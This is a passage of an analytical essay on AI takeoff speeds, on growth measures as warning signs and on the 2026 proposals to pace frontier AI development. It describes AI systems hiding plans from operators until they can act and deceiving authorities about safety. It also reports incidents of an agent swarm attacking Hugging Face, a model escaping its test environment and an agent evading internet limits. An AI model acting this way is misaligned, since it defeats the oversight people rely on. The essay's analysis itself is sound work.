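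The historical record gives him some support. On his list of doublings since year 1, no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it. A jump from two decades to one year would break that pattern by a wide margin. On Roodman's fitted curve, output also doubles three or four times while the doubling time falls from four years to one. But the early figures are poor, and neither pattern comes from a world with advanced AI.

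A slow takeoff would make it obvious that AI was transforming the world while people could still act. Researchers could test safety methods on AI that was powerful but not yet overwhelming, and governments could respond to problems they had seen. Christiano warns that all this would happen within a few years, so a country that needs seven years to pass a law would still be too late.

A comment under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what the definition requires by supposing that AI can do anything people can do, so that total output is human output plus AI output. The takeoff then counts as slow if AI output grows by a factor of about three a year or less. The table shows world growth in two such economies, assuming human output grows 3% a year.

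| Year | AI output triples every year | AI output grows tenfold every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four years before the first one-year doubling | 6% | 3% |
| Three years before | 11% | 3% |
| Two years before | 24% | 4% |
| One year before | 53% | 14% |
| Year of the doubling | 102% | 103% |

With tripling, output more than doubles over the four years before the one-year doubling, and anyone who follows the figures has about three years' notice. With tenfold growth, output rises by only 27% over the same four years. Two years before the end, growth is 4%, which would look like just a good year.

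### The point of no return

Even three years' notice does not help if the outcome is already settled. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could be well before any visible disaster. If a company trains a dangerous AI that nobody can later shut down, the point of no return may be the day the company deployed it or the day its training finished. Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to be a period when people gradually lose influence.

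He argues that growth figures give warning only if AI raises world growth well before it causes a point of no return. Growth rises only after someone has built a system that can do a lot of useful work and businesses have put it to use. AI causes a point of no return only after someone has built a system that can take or hold power and the system, or its owner, has acted.

Suppose that AI capable of doubling world growth appears in 2030, and that factories and offices need four years to adopt it. AI capable of seizing power appears in 2032 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2033, before growth picks up in 2034, even though the economically useful AI appeared two years before the dangerous AI.

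Kokotajlo gives several reasons why economic growth might lag behind the danger. New AI tends to be expensive at first. An AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run couldn't replace many office workers, but it could make a political faction far more effective, and its cost would be about 0.0003% of world output. Wars can also move faster than markets. Cortés needed about two years to conquer Mexico, while a new product may take longer than that to displace an old one. And if rival governments keep their best research secret, it won't add much to economic growth, however advanced it is.

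An AI could be dangerous without an army. It might only have to convince the authorities that the safety method used on it had worked, at a time when many respected people were already saying so.

Kokotajlo also argues that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably accelerate world growth. "Dozens" is debatable, since it isn't clear that even a large nuclear war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but destroying a city is certainly easier than doubling its output.

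He accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years later. But he claims that the two are only loosely connected, and that either can happen without the other. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over a country's largest computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents but far too expensive to transform the economy. Output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which meets Christiano's definition, but people lost control before the four-year doubling started.

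Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that help people respond. He asks whether smaller AI failures come before large ones, whether many people are worried, and whether the AI systems in use differ enough that they don't all fail together. He also asks how strange the world has become and how many projects share the lead. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they matter more to whether anyone could prevent a disaster.

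Kokotajlo says Christiano remained unconvinced when they discussed the post. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each version widely before a much better one replaced it. That is plausible for software, which a company can send to millions of customers overnight, but less so for robots and factories. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt summarize evidence that steam engines, dynamos and computers required costly reorganization, which may have lowered output at first.

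### What an acceleration looks like from inside

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and the Philippines, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thinks many of the people they ruled or threatened had already passed the point of no return. Yet on his graph of world output, growth in 1700 still seems to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The acceleration associated with the industrial revolution came later.

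A critic in the comments, apparently Christiano, replied that by 1700 anyone looking in the right place could already have seen extraordinary growth. He used population data, which is better documented than output. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| Period | Britain | World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000–1500 | 500 years | 770 years |
| 1500–1700 | 180 years | 385 years |
| 1700–1820 | 90 years | 170 years |

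Even the British growth rate before 1500 was unusually fast. If world population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but standard estimates put the increase closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo answered that several earlier centuries had also seen fast growth, some of it recovery from disasters. By his figures, an observer could first have reasonably suspected a new era in 1700, after the conquests had happened.

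The critic then applied the case to a modern economy, supposing that American output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer could not be fairly sure that something fundamental had changed until the end of the seven years, and by then a lot of strange things would already have happened. Kokotajlo suggested that until about the fifth of those seven years, respectable economists could still attribute the faster growth to recovery and noise. The two now hardly disagreed, and Kokotajlo said the industrial revolution seemed to support his view less than he had thought.

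The modern version is the more useful part of the exchange because it assumes good statistics, whereas nobody in 1700 had a figure for world output. But even modern figures can be hard to interpret. World growth exceeded 6% in 2021 because the economy was recovering from the pandemic, and the IMF was still revising its figure for 2025 well into 2026. A rise from 3% to 5% could easily go unexplained for a year or two. A rise to 20% would be unmistakable, but on the tripling path in the first table, it comes only two years before output doubles within a year.

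### Yudkowsky's ordinary economy

Yudkowsky doesn't expect even a late warning from growth figures. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. In that scenario, people would not live to see world output grow by 3,000% a year.

The first of his two reasons is that regulation and habit hold the economy back more than a shortage of clever ideas does. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but selling it takes years of trials and approvals. Cities forbid much of the housing that people would pay for, and an AI that built homes would face the same rules. He suggests that a company close to building a world-ending AI might use the same technology to make a truly self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. He thinks an AI would show up in growth figures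 only if it could get around such barriers, and that an AI capable of that would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone.

His other reason is that small improvements can cross a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons die out. If it leads to 1.001, they multiply. After 10,000 generations,

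0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

The two reactors are almost identical but behave completely differently. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. An AI's ability to hide a plan can also cross a threshold. If it can hide only 95% of the plan from its operators, it has reason to wait until it can hide all of it, and then it has reason to act. The operators might see nothing alarming at either stage.

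Christiano doubts that the dangerous system could appear suddenly. He argues that if a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month. He expects AI to speed up AI research gradually, making the whole field twice as fast at some point, twice as fast again perhaps six months later, and twice as fast again three months after that. He also doubts that every country would forbid all the useful things AI could build, such as factories, solar panels and computer chips.

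He does think an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then suddenly start. He also expects world growth to reach 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but he admits that this might come too late to help.

Yudkowsky's reactor comparison shows that an abrupt change is possible, but not whether AI research has a similar threshold or how close anyone is to it. His point about regulation is stronger because it explains why growth might stay low even if AI is powerful. Christiano fairly objects that a view consistent with almost anything happening before a disaster is very hard to test, although a disaster without warning would by its nature be hard to test for.

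### What else to watch

World growth shows no sign of a takeoff so far. The IMF expects 3.1% growth in 2026, which is below the pre-pandemic average. But other measures of AI have changed a great deal.

#### Revenue

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running at more than $65 billion a year. Axios reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running near $70 billion a year. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year and all of it counted as new output, it would add 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 0.6 in the second. So AI revenue could grow very fast for two years without clearly changing the growth figures.

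In 2023, a defender of slow takeoff proposed using AI revenue to test the two views. His side expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose the other side thinks AI revenue could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion before then, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue above $100 billion would rule out four of those six steps. The other side would have given that only a one-in-three chance, so the odds should shift threefold toward slow takeoff.

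Another researcher objected that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much ordinary AI earns, just as conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly tritium decays. He has a point about the threefold figure, which comes from a range he never accepted. Still, AI that earns over $100 billion a year counts against the simplest version of the fast view, in which AI does little of value until it can do everything.

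Revenue could also reveal a shift of power if one company's share of the total kept rising. But revenue figures leave out systems that a company or an army keeps for its own use, and competition can hold prices far below what the AI is worth to its users.

#### AI research

A measure of research should move before revenue does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. It concluded that by October 2026, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many test scores, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

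Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI use and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

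If the central estimate is right, something close to Christiano's first doubling of research speed has happened at one company, though he was talking about the whole field. Meanwhile, the world economy grew at its usual pace. This is consistent with both Christiano's prediction that AI would speed up research gradually and Kokotajlo's warning that research could get far ahead of economic output.

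Research speed also matters for power. If one company makes two years of progress in a year while a rival makes one, its lead grows by a year's worth of the rival's work. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether a gap between companies is opening. Outsiders may also learn of a gap late, because the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate.

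#### The length of tasks

METR also estimates each AI's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found in January that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. By May, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November update and finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

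Equal multiples on this scale aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This means the doubling time can stay steady even when the speed of AI improvement changes a lot.

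The tasks are also weighted toward work that a computer can check. METR's November update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), includes some that require judgment. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with records of real work at OpenAI and Google, where AI manages much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend extrapolated from METR's chart.

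Time horizons are probably the best early evidence about speed, because researchers can test a model before any business has adopted it. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to convert them directly into dates. Time horizons are much less useful as evidence about how power is distributed. An AI that completes month-long tasks is much more worrying if one company has it than if fifty do, but its time horizon is the same in both cases.

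#### Computing power

Shares of computing power come closest to measuring who could pull ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of that total, up from 40% in 2019. The estimate covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and is now more than a year old, so current shares may be quite different.

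A large share of the chips doesn't guarantee the best AI, since better methods can make up for less hardware. But once AI can do research, whoever has the most chips can run the most AI researchers. Growth figures could show no sign of a company gaining this advantage. If one company bought chips that would otherwise have gone to its rivals, its share would rise while world output stayed about the same.

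## What follows for proposals to slow development?

Anyone who wants to slow development has to decide what should slow down and who should do it, because a law that slowed world growth could leave one company's advantage over its rivals intact. A company could gain such an advantage by buying up its rivals' chips, for example, without changing world growth. Some proposals would slow the whole economy. Others would slow frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time), or only the company or country that is ahead. Differential development would delay dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

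| Proposal | If speed is the danger | If unequal growth is the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the whole economy | Gives people more years per doubling, at a high price, and may barely delay AI | Leaves the ranking alone and postpones the day when a fast-growing group overtakes the rest |
| Slow frontier AI everywhere | Acts on the likeliest cause of explosive growth | Keeps the leaders in front, unless the rules let others catch up |
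| Slow only the leader | Delays the frontier by no more than the leader's lead | Narrows the gap, which helps or hurts depending on who is second |
| Differential development | Gives safeguards time to catch up while most growth continues | Helps if many people get the protective technology, and may hurt if only a few do |

Slowing the whole economy looks worst on either view. If world growth fell from 3% to 2% for 25 years, output would end up 22% lower than otherwise. AI companies could still spend more every year, and a poorer world would remain exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear arsenals. Even Yudkowsky, who suspected that slower growth would help, did not want anyone to try to cause it, and the serious proposals are all about AI.

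### A cap on computing power

A proposal from 2023 would limit how fast the computing power used to train an AI can grow, to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, suggested the figure. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit would rise each year by a factor of

10^0.2 = 1.58

and double every 18 months. Computing power in the largest training runs has actually grown about 4.5-fold a year, which doubles it in under six months. Under the cap, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until March 2029, six years after it did.

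Supporters of the cap argue that prices, contracts and careers take years to adjust to a new technology. They guessed that the economy needed five to ten years to absorb the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed within months, which they thought brought more disruption without much more benefit. Critics replied that a firm can skip a generation, just as some countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. The critics seem right that a better model is worth having sooner. But the supporters have a point about jobs, because it is easier to find new work for people who lose their jobs over ten years than for the same number who lose them in one.

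A bigger weakness of the cap is that it leaves out better methods. Epoch has estimated that improved algorithms let companies get the same result with about a third as much computing power each year. Combining the two gives the growth of "effective" computing power:

without the cap: 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year

with the cap: 1.58 × 3 = 4.7-fold a year

At these rates, an AI system that was five years away would arrive in a little over eight years. Even a complete freeze on the size of training runs would delay it only to about year twelve. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, effective computing power would grow 14-fold a year under the cap, slightly faster than it would with no cap and threefold improvement.

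The wording of a cap also affects whether a trailing company can catch up. Suppose one company trains with 100 units of computing power and its rival with 25. If the law lets each company increase its computing power by 58% a year, and both do, the rival stays at a quarter of the leader's level. If the law instead sets a maximum for any single training run, as the 2023 proposal did, the rival can keep growing 4.5-fold a year until it reaches the maximum.

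| | Leader | Rival, if the law limits each company's growth | Rival, if the law limits the largest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| After one year | 158 | 40 | 112 |
| After two years | 251 | 63 | 251 |

The two laws would slow the frontier by the same amount, but the first would protect the leader's advantage and the second would end it within two years. Someone who worries only about speed could accept either law, but anyone worried about unequal growth should strongly prefer the second, as long as it's safe for more companies to reach the frontier.

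### The pacing proposals of 2026

The public campaign to slow frontier AI grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, supporters circulated a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a personal essay in favor of the letter, argues that very rapid change would strain institutions that are already fragile. It also raises the concern that the need to pay off debts and justify valuations pushes the leading companies to hurry.

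A separate plan from July calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is for the development of superintelligence to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The slower pace is meant to make it easier to deal with loss of control, job losses and governments that can't make policy fast enough. The plan also lists the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies as a problem, so it responds to both fears.

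Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been moving in the same direction. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

His own proposal came in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

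1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that somebody can check whether the companies keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify them.

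Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability, and to spend that time on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something relevant to study.

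In November, Amodei (2026) added proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules on the overall pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait, but the company could use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, though he doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Regulators could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

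The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. If AI could design and train its successor in 30 days, a company could go through about twelve generations in a year without a wait. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to 120 days and cut the number to three. But the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Companies might respond by making fewer, larger improvements, or many small ones that each fall short of "much more capable".

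### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei's September essay. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. Siddiqui (2026) describes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* a September staff meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

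Altman then backed Amodei's plan and promised to let evaluators in. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would give society more time before it had to deal with new products, but it could also make power more unequal, because the companies would keep using AI that nobody else had.

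Governments were less welcoming. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Later in September, however, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House also reached an accord with leading companies, which Amodei notes advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord relies on companies to police themselves.

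OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says puts it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause followed several security incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. In one incident, an agent got around limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images.

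Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day waiting period, a shorter version of the one Amodei wants in law. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are to follow. However, smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

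OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. The company wants to limit how far superintelligence can surpass people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of what models gain from reasoning step by step. The proposal also has no means of enforcement.

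Both companies went on releasing frontier models during the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. By 30 November it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let embedded evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. This weakens the whole plan, since rivals have little reason to slow down if nobody can check that the others are doing so.

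### What a two-year delay costs

A two-year delay costs whatever growth would have taken place in those two years. If output would otherwise double every D years, an economy that didn't wait would be 2^(2/D) times as large as one that stood still. At today's doubling time,

2^(2/23) = 1.06

so the difference is about 6%. If output would otherwise double every year, the difference is a factor of four. But a pause on frontier AI would not stop ordinary growth, so the last column of the table assumes that the waiting economy still grows by 3% a year.

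| Doubling time without the delay | Size compared with an economy that stands still | Size compared with one growing 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | 1.06 times | about the same |
| 10 years | 1.15 times | 1.08 times |
| 2.6 years | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 months | 256 times | 241 times |

These figures make the delay look worse than it is, because the waiting economy still reaches every level of wealth, only two years later. If both economies eventually hit the same physical limits, the gap closes. The people who die in the meantime lose the most. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years afterwards.

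Jones's formula for well-being gives a rough idea of how much safety the delay would have to buy. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and at most 7 with unlimited wealth. Someone with 40 years to live therefore loses at most 2 units by waiting two years for unlimited wealth. If AI killed everyone, she would lose up to 40 × 7 = 280 units. The delay is worth it for her if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least

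2 / 280 = 0.7 percentage points

The required reduction is larger if AI would also halve death rates. About 1.5% of the world's people die every two years, and half of them might have lived. If each person who might have lived lost twenty years of life at unlimited wealth, the required reduction would rise to about 1.1 percentage points.

If the risk of extinction is 5%, the lower of the median answers in the survey that Jones cites, a two-year delay would have to remove between a seventh and a fifth of that risk to be worthwhile. Amodei expects it to remove more than that if researchers use the time well. But someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should reject the delay on these numbers, because even removing the whole risk would not justify it. Counting future generations would make the delay easier to justify.

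### What the time buys

A two-year delay gives a government little extra time to act. Suppose that explosive growth would begin in three years and that a country needs seven years to recognize a new danger and pass a law. With the delay, it would have five years, which is still too few. Alternatively, growth could begin on schedule but at a slower pace. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that output would otherwise double every year and that the country starts on a second law as soon as it has passed the first.

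| | Growth before the first law takes effect, in year 7 | Growth between the first law and the second, in year 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 16-fold | 128-fold |
| Two-year delay, then yearly doubling | 4-fold | 128-fold |
| No delay, but doubling every two years | 4-fold | 11-fold |

The delay and the slower pace help equally with the first law, but only the slower pace helps with every later law. The slower pace also gives up much more growth. By year 14, the economy that waited would be 512 times its original size, compared with about 45 times for the one that grew at half speed.

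Whether a one-time delay or a slower pace is better depends on what people need the time for. If safety researchers are two years away from a method that will work for all later AI, a delay is enough, and society can then grow as fast as it likes. If each new generation of AI brings new dangers, a slower pace makes more sense. Amodei's essay contains both ideas, since he wants an extra year or two for alignment research and a waiting period for every generation.

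A delay may improve safety less than its length suggests if researchers waste it or if the most useful experiments need models that nobody is allowed to train. This makes a pause hard to time. An early pause would sacrifice little economic growth, because AI hardly affects growth yet, but researchers would learn less from the weaker models available. They would learn more during a later pause, but it would sacrifice much more growth, with less certainty that it had come in time.

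### What a pause does to leads

If the leading company stops alone, it delays the frontier only until the second-placed company catches up, so a company three months ahead can delay it by at most three months. Amodei considers even a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker also says that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

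A two-year US pause that China didn't join would turn an American lead of six to twelve months into a deficit of twelve to eighteen. If output doubles every year, China's would be two to nearly three times America's, by the lead calculation used earlier. Someone who fears only an unbeatable leader might welcome a shorter pause that brought the two countries level, but nobody could be sure it would end at the right moment, and the country that caught up might be the more dangerous one.

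Amodei wants to slow AI development without losing the American lead. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with stronger protection against model theft. This would slow both the leader and the countries behind it. The plan makes sense if the main danger is an authoritarian government with superintelligent AI. But it also resembles Forethought's account of how one bloc could outgrow the rest of the world, so a Chinese official who fears American dominance has little reason to find it reassuring.

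If every company pauses and knowledge also stops spreading, companies keep their current ranking. Otherwise, those that are behind can catch up by copying what the leaders have already done. That would reduce the risk of one company taking control, but more companies would be ready to race when the pause ended. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so all the companies might advance afterward in one large jump instead of several small ones.

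### Who would enforce it?

A regulator that can stop any company from training or using a model holds a great deal of power. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei's lengthy writing about aligning AI never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects strict rules to favor established companies, which can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. According to UA.News, it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's essay.

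The risk of abuse is much greater for a long pause than for a short one. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, a training run that takes 59,000 chips today would take about 6,600 after two years, still enough to fill a large, visible data center. After ten years it would take a single chip, and the authorities would have to watch almost everyone who owned a powerful computer.

Some critics think only a tyranny could slow AI development. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Nora Belrose's fear that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban could lead to permanent tyranny, and Matthew Barnett's view that an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state". Others reply that treaties usually fail because countries ignore them or refuse to sign them. The agreement to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer succeeded without anything like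 a world government. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and AI that did everyone's work would be much harder to replace.

Barnett also doubts that a pause would end on schedule. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he notes that calls for strict regulation quickly went from almost unheard of to commonplace, and he expects the demands to grow as AI improves. Other temporary bans have lasted for decades. But the value of what a pause held back would grow every year, so governments would face increasing pressure to end it.

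### Would pausing AI mean pausing growth?

Supporters of a pause often say they favor technology and economic growth, with AI as the single exception. Barnett argues that this position will become less credible over time. If AI that can replace human labor raises growth tenfold or more, it will account for nearly all growth, and stopping it will amount to stopping technological progress in general. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the inventions that came later.

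The arithmetic supports him about the later stages. If the economy grew by 30% a year with AI and 3% without it, a two-year halt that removed AI's contribution to growth would leave output more than a third lower than it would otherwise have been. Today the same halt would barely affect world output.

One reply is that stopping the development of more capable AI would not stop people from using the AI they already had. A commenter on Barnett's argument predicted that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI became no more intelligent after 2027, because companies would keep finding uses for it, particularly in robots. He expected robots to do at least 10% of manual labor by 2030. Barnett was very skeptical, pointing out that most plans for a pause would restrict the supply of chips, which are also needed to train advanced robots. The commenter's forecast looks optimistic,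 but he was right to distinguish between developing AI and using it. Electric motors spread through factories for decades after their invention, and if a rule in 1900 had banned building more powerful ones, factory owners could still have found many new uses for the existing ones.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also replies that when regulation has held back one industry, economic growth and innovation have continued through others. This is good evidence that a pause on AI would not cause stagnation, but it can't show that other industries would make up for the loss of explosive growth, because no industry has ever offered that before.

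Barnett also questions whether AI is uniquely dangerous. Farming destroyed many hunter-gatherer societies, often violently, and he thinks people who treat the end of humanity as the end of everything make the same mistake as a tribe that thought it was the whole world. He hopes for peaceful coexistence but thinks digital minds would matter too. Many readers will reject the comparison for good reasons. The suffering of those hunter-gatherers is a reason to avoid repeating it, and we don't yet know whether AI systems have experiences that matter. But Barnett's economic argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because someone who cares only about humans still has to decide how much growth to give up for safety.

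### Vinding's doubts

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, the writer Magnus Vinding says he thinks advocates of a pause are too confident that it would help, though he does not oppose campaigning for one. He finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm. Even if a pause would help, its advocates might achieve more by working on something else. His priority is to prevent futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale, and he considers working on that directly more promising than campaigning for a pause.

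Vinding also objects to the common view that losing control to AI is bad and keeping human control is good, because humans could use their control to create terrible suffering. He cites the researcher Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. For someone with that view, a pause that only made human control more likely would have almost no expected value.

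Few people are that uncertain, and most would give much more weight to human survival. But Vinding's objection also applies to the fear of concentrated power. "Human control" could mean control by elected governments or by one dictator, and a pause that kept AI obedient might lead to either. Supporters of a pause therefore need a plan for who will control AI when it ends.

### Slowing some things and speeding up others

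Wei Dai's example of a race between safe and dangerous AI shows the appeal of differential development. Safe AI needs twice as much work as dangerous AI but gets a tenth as much effort. If everyone worked at half speed, dangerous AI would arrive after 200 years instead of 100, and safe AI would still be only 5% finished. For safe AI to arrive first without extra workers, a little over 60% of the work on dangerous AI would have to move to safety, bringing safety's share to about two thirds of all the work.

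The waiting periods and staff transfers of 2026 are small steps in this direction. The waiting period slows the use of new models for general AI research but exempts safety work, and Anthropic is moving engineers from that research to safety work. OpenAI's thresholds have a similar purpose, because a company could go faster by improving its safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that common standards are meant to stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones.

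Protective work can be hard to tell from dangerous work. An AI that finds security holes helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. If a company can use its newest model for "safety research" without waiting, it has a reason to label as much of its research as possible that way. Embedded evaluators could challenge the label if they can see the work.

Protective technology can also make power more unequal. A method that makes AI reliably follow its owner's instructions reduces the risk of losing control of it, but it would also help a ruler who wanted soldiers and officials that never refuse an order. People who fear both dangers would want to develop, at the same time, ways for several independent groups to check AI systems for secret loyalties.
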